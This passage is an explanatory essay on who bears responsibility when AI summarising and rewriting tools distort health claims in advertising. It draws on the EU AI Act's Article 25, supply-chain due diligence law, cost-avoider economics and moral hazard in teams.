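A magazine that accepts editorial responsibility for an AI summary at least gives an injured reader someone to hold to account. In the skin cream example, however, the company, the agency and the influencer can all point to one another, or to the makers of the four tools. Thompson (1980), a political theorist, described this problem in governments, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is difficult to hold any of them morally responsible. He called it the problem of many hands.

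### Excuses and overseers

Thompson preferred to judge each person separately, and rejected the two common answers of blaming whoever is in charge or blaming the group as a whole. In *Designing Responsibility* (2017), he set two conditions for holding someone responsible: their act or omission helped cause the outcome, and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion.

Some familiar excuses fail this test. The marketing assistant can't escape responsibility by saying that a colleague would have forwarded the summary anyway, because the colleague could say the same, and accepting the excuse from everyone would leave nobody responsible. Ignorance doesn't excuse someone who was negligent in not knowing. The company's managers could not have predicted the exact words "stops itching", but they should have known that a busy assistant would forward some summaries unread.

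Even after a fair investigation, the individual faults may seem small compared with the harm. Thompson therefore suggests appointing overseers in advance to find weaknesses in how an organisation works and get them fixed. If they neglect this job, everyone knows whom to blame. Overseers need both independence and inside knowledge, but the people who know an organisation best often depend on it.

The skin cream company could put one employee outside the marketing department in charge of its procedure for health claims. That would help with the first three steps of the chain. The agency and the influencer work outside the company, so that employee could oversee them only through contracts.

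### The accountability horizon

Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) describe a related problem in AI supply chains. Participants may know little about others even one or two steps away, a limit researchers call the "accountability horizon". One of their examples is copywriting software built on OpenAI's GPT-3. An agency that subscribes to such software deals with the seller and may know nothing about how OpenAI trained the model. If the software starts producing exaggerated copy, the agency may be unable to tell which company caused the problem.

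Public information helps outsiders only a little in tracing content through the supply chain. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 13,000 public documents to map relationships between about 9,700 organisations. The map can show that a software company has announced a partnership with a model developer, but it leaves out private deals and wouldn't show which model processed a particular advertisement.

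People who use AI often don't learn about its risks, according to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, because suppliers keep the risks confidential or don't know they have created them. Companies also have a reason not to test their tools. If a toolmaker measures how often its summariser strengthens medical claims, a claimant could use the results against it, whereas a toolmaker that measures nothing can plead ignorance. A sensible rule would therefore treat failure to test as a fault in itself.

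The paper proposes dividing responsibility according to what each participant contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented, while keeping the organisation that uses the AI primarily responsible. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* starts from the similar principles of control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. These criteria are reasonable, but they can assign responsibility to different people. For example, the summariser's maker may know most about its error rate, while the company controls the trial report and the influencer controls the post.

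One answer is to give the parties in the chain different duties. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between stopping a harm, correcting it, compensating for it and preventing it. The influencer can delete the caption within seconds, but the company is better placed to supply the correct wording and to pay an injured reader. The summariser's maker can make the same problem less likely for other customers.

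### Article 25 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act divides duties along the supply chain of "high-risk" AI systems. These include some systems used in areas such as employment and education, and some safety components of products. Most duties fall on the provider, normally the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name. Under Article 25, another organisation can become the provider in three ways.

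| What the organisation does | Example |
|---|---|
| Puts its own name on a high-risk system | A recruitment agency sells another company's applicant-ranking tool under its own brand |
| Substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk | An employer adds analysis of applicants' videos to a screening tool |
| Changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk | A company turns a general chatbot into a tool that ranks job applicants |

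The original provider then loses its provider duties for that system but must help the new provider. According to the amended text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, this can include handing over technical documentation, giving access for testing and disclosing "known limitations and failure modes". A summariser's known tendency to drop expressions of doubt is the kind of information the new provider needs. But a toolmaker can avoid this duty to help by clearly stating that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one.

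Article 25 also covers companies that supply models, tools or other components for a high-risk system. These suppliers and the system's provider must agree in writing what information and help the provider will get. The duty doesn't apply to free and open-source components, unless they are general-purpose AI models. The EU's AI Office may publish voluntary contract terms for these agreements.

These duties are not yet in force. A July 2026 regulation, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, they will apply from December 2, 2027 to standalone systems and from August 2, 2028 to systems built into products.

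#### Why most rewriting tools fall outside these rules

Advertising a skin cream is not one of the Act's high-risk uses, so Article 25 gives the agency no right to learn about the summariser's weaknesses. Even in high-risk areas, the Act treats many rewriting tasks as low-risk. *Recital 53 Supplementing human activity and pattern recognition*, a part of the Act's introduction reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, gives as examples tools that make a finished document's tone more professional, align it with a brand's messaging, or translate initial documents. The exception doesn't cover systems that profile people.

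The recital's reasoning is that such tools add only a layer to work a person has already done and don't affect the substance of a decision. But in experiments on AI editing, models changed the meaning of essays even when researchers asked them to correct only the grammar. If a tool polishing a reference letter turns "has some experience of managing staff" into "is an experienced manager", the employer might hire a different person.

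The boundary is also unclear for general tools. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank, considers HR employees who rank applicants themselves but use a general AI assistant to summarise CVs. It is uncertain whether this makes their company the provider of a high-risk system. If it did, many ordinary employers would have a provider's duties. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) contain practical examples of what counts as high-risk, but they are not binding.

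Another of CERRE's examples shows how a chain can become less safe even though every system in it complies with the rules. A hospital uses four AI systems from different companies. The first estimates how risky an operation is for a patient, and two others use that estimate, one to advise on anaesthesia and the other to set how easily an alarm goes off after surgery. An update makes the first system more accurate for elderly patients but slightly changes what its scores mean. The alarm system may then perform worse, even though nobody has changed it. The update probably doesn't count as a substantial modification, so it triggers no new assessment of the chain.

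#### How warnings should travel

*Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) compares having every supplier send information directly to the provider of a high-risk system with having each supplier pass it to the next company in the chain. Article 25 refers to agreements between the provider and its suppliers, which suggests direct contact, but a provider can't sign an agreement with a supplier it doesn't know about. Schnurr therefore recommends passing information step by step through existing contracts, and limiting the duty under Article 25 to suppliers that have a direct contract with the provider about the high-risk system.

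This is practical, but it makes the accountability horizon part of the law. It also turns the warning into another text that companies can shorten. "Our tool often removes doubts from medical findings" could reach users as "AI can make mistakes", and they would not know what to check. Requiring each company to forward the original warning with its own would prevent this and cost companies almost nothing. Schnurr's paper belongs to a series that received support or input from companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, and large suppliers would benefit from the narrow duty the paper recommends.

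### What due diligence for goods can teach

Some laws on physical goods make buyers look beyond their direct suppliers. Under the EU's Conflict Minerals Regulation of 2017, larger importers of tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold have to check whether the trade finances armed groups. Metal importers must identify the smelters and refiners in their supply chains, even if they bought from a trader. Smelters matter because they combine ore from many mines, which makes it very hard to tell where the metal came from by examining it.

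Germany's Supply Chain Due Diligence Act of 2021 was more lenient. It required large companies to regularly analyse the risks at their direct suppliers, but to investigate indirect suppliers only if the companies had concrete indications of a violation.

The first summary in a rewriting chain resembles a smelter in a mineral supply chain, because it removes details that nobody can recover from the summary alone. It deserves more attention than a later step that only changes the layout. A warning sign, such as an absolute medical promise without any supporting document, can also trigger a duty to examine earlier steps.

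Text is easier to check against its source than goods such as phones, which a manufacturer can't compare with the mine that supplied the materials. An advertiser that has the trial report can compare the finished caption with it, and so doesn't need to inspect every company that handled the text in between.

The skin cream company may want to keep unpublished trial data confidential rather than give it to an influencer. Schnurr suggests that AI suppliers could show sensitive information to a trusted third party, which would verify it without passing it on. Similarly, a reviewer bound to secrecy could compare the caption with the report and tell the influencer whether they match. This might be worth the expense for a national campaign but not for a single post. The laws on goods similarly exempt many smaller companies or importers.

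### Who can prevent the error most cheaply?

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that accident law should reduce the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. One way is to make the party that could have prevented the accident at the lowest cost, the "cheapest cost avoider", pay for it. That party then has a reason to take precautions that cost less than the accidents they would prevent.

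Suppose a false advertisement causes $1,000 of harm whenever someone publishes it. The first tool in the chain introduces an error 10% of the time, and the later steps together introduce one 5% of the time. The total risk is slightly under 15% because both errors can occur in the same text. The company can check the first tool's output for $5 and catch 90% of its errors. A final reviewer without the source text has to research the claim from scratch, which costs $50 and catches only half of all errors. With the source, the final check costs $10 and catches 90%.

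| Check | Cost of checking | Remaining risk | Expected harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 15% | $150 | $150 |
| Early check | $5 | 6% | $60 | $65 |
| Final check without the source | $50 | 7.5% | $75 | $125 |
| Final check with the source | $10 | 1.5% | $15 | $25 |
| Early check and final check with the source | $15 | 0.6% | $6 | $21 |

The early check leaves 1% from the first step and the full 5% from later ones. The final check with the source is the cheapest single check because it covers the whole chain. Giving the last reviewer the source lowers the total cost from $125 to $25, so access to the source is worth up to $100.

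#### Changing the assumptions

The best choice depends on how much harm an error can do. With the same error rates and prices, the cheapest option changes as follows:

| Harm from a false text | Cheapest option |
|---|---|
| Below about $56 | No check |
| About $56 to $111 | Early check |
| About $111 to $556 | Final check with the source |
| Above about $556 | Both checks |

This is a reason not to impose the same duty on a restaurant's menu and a patient's medication leaflet.

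Doing both checks saves money at $1,000 only if they tend to miss different errors. If the correlation between their misses is above about 0.44, the second check costs more than it saves. Two checks by similar AI models could easily waste money, while an AI check followed by a review by a person who reads the source might not.

An early check can also be cheaper than a final one. This happens when the later steps add errors less than about 0.6% of the time, because nearly all the errors are already there for the early check to catch. It also happens when the final check against the source costs more than $50, for example because the reviewer has to commission a translation of the report.

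Reuse makes early checks more valuable. If 20 agencies turn the same summary into 20 advertisements, the total cost with final checks alone is $500. Adding one $5 check of the shared summary lowers this to $325.

The toolmaker may be able to prevent errors even more cheaply, because one improvement helps all its customers. Suppose the maker of the first tool could halve the tool's error rate for $200,000, and its customers publish 10,000 texts like this one. If nobody checks them, the improvement prevents $500,000 of harm, well above its cost. If everyone makes the final check with the source, it prevents only $50,000. The case for a toolmaker's duty is therefore stronger when users are likely to check badly, as the experiments on busy and trusting reviewers suggest they are.

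Courts rarely know these numbers. A judge can more easily ask who had the source, who saw the final wording and who could stop publication. In the skin cream example, the company has the source but doesn't automatically see the caption. It becomes the party that can check the caption most easily only if the influencer has to send the caption back before posting.

### Why people who share a loss check too little

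The economist Bengt Holmström studied what happens when several people work on something together and share the result. In *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), he showed that each person has too little reason to make an effort when nobody can observe individual contributions. Let b be the benefit of some extra effort to the whole team, c its cost to the member who makes it, and s that member's share of the benefit. The effort is worthwhile for the team if

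b > c

but worthwhile for the member only if

s × b > c

The two conditions always agree only if s is 1. The team's shares add up to 1, so this can be true for at most one member.

Suppose the company, the agency and the influencer would each pay a third of any harm, and none of them has the source. Checking the content would cost $50 and reduce the expected harm by $75, but whoever checked it would save only $25 of that. So none of them checks, even though a check would leave the group better off.

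With the source, the same three face a different problem. A $10 check reduces the loss each of them bears from $50 to $5, so any of them would rather do it than have nobody do it. But whoever checks also bears the $10, for a total of $15, so each would prefer that someone else did it. If they all wait, each bears $50.

Holmström proposes letting an outsider impose penalties that total more than the group's loss, so that each member has enough to lose. Separately fining everyone who failed to check can have this effect. A fault-based rule can also work if participants who checked properly pay nothing and those who didn't must cover the loss. This rule requires evidence of who checked, which a provenance record can partly supply.

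### Four ways to divide the duty

Holding only the last signer liable is appealing because it is simple. An injured reader knows whom to sue, and nobody can free-ride because one person bears the whole loss. That person also has a strong reason to demand the source, since having it saves the signer $100 in the cost example.

The rule works badly if the signer can't get the source or can't afford to pay. An influencer with $200 in savings can pay only $200 of a $1,000 claim, so liability gives her less reason to check than the harm would justify. Companies could also deliberately choose signers who can't pay. Once the company knows it will never have to pay, it has no financial reason to spend $5 on the early check, even when doing both checks would cost the least overall.

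Making **each participant responsible for their own step** seems fairer, because nobody pays for a change that someone else made. It also works within the accountability horizon, because each participant only has to compare the text they received with the text they produced. Suppose the agency's rewrite causes all the later errors, and the company and the agency can each run a $5 check that catches 90% of their own mistakes. The total cost is $25, the same as for one final check against the source.

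But every additional step needs another check, and someone has to prove where the error entered. If the intermediate versions are gone, the injured reader may get no compensation. Even with perfect records, responsibility for gradual changes is hard to assign, because every participant could claim to have made only a minor edit.

Under **joint liability**, the reader can be paid without finding the faulty step. The companies, which have the records and know their contracts, can then argue about how to divide the cost. Hilbert considers joint and several liability appropriate when nobody can separate the contributions to a harm, and the special master in *Lacey* avoided such a separation by ordering both law firms to pay. The rule also encourages companies to choose careful partners, since they may have to pay for a careless partner's mistakes.

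The main objection to joint liability is that a participant with a small share of the fault may have to pay for everyone, simply because it has money or insurance. Large companies that fear this could stop working with small agencies. Joint liability also doesn't end free-riding, because participants who expect to split the damages later receive only part of the savings from checking the content themselves.

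Hilbert points to US law on toxic waste sites, which makes each polluter prove that it should pay less. A similar rule for AI tools would reward participants for keeping records of their own step. He also mentions the US vaccine injury fund, financed by a tax on every dose. A fund for AI errors could compensate people when nobody can trace the tool responsible, but a flat tax would charge careful and careless toolmakers the same.

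Participants can divide the duty by contract, using warranties and indemnities. A warranty is a promise that something is true, and an indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's loss. The skin cream company could warrant that its copy matches an attached trial report. The influencer could promise to post only approved wording, and the company could agree to indemnify her if she does. Participants usually know more about their chain than a court does, so they can assign each check to whoever can do it most cheaply and adjust the price to match. The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) recommends contracts for a similar problem, in which it is unclear who must comply with the AI Act after one company modifies another's model.

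These advantages depend on real negotiation. Cobbe and colleagues note that AI providers use standard-form contracts, at least for smaller customers, so an influencer is unlikely to persuade a large toolmaker to guarantee the accuracy of a caption. Buyers may also not know which information to ask for, as *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* points out, and suppliers may refuse to share it. Customers do have some protection against other risks. In 2023, for example, Microsoft promised to defend business customers against copyright claims over its Copilot tools, but that promise doesn't cover false health claims.

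An indemnity also helps only if the company that gave it can pay. If the agency promises to cover the influencer's losses and then goes bankrupt, she still has to pay the reader. The reader signed none of these contracts and usually can't enforce them. Contracts can therefore divide the cost among the participants, but they can't replace a legal duty to the person the text harms.
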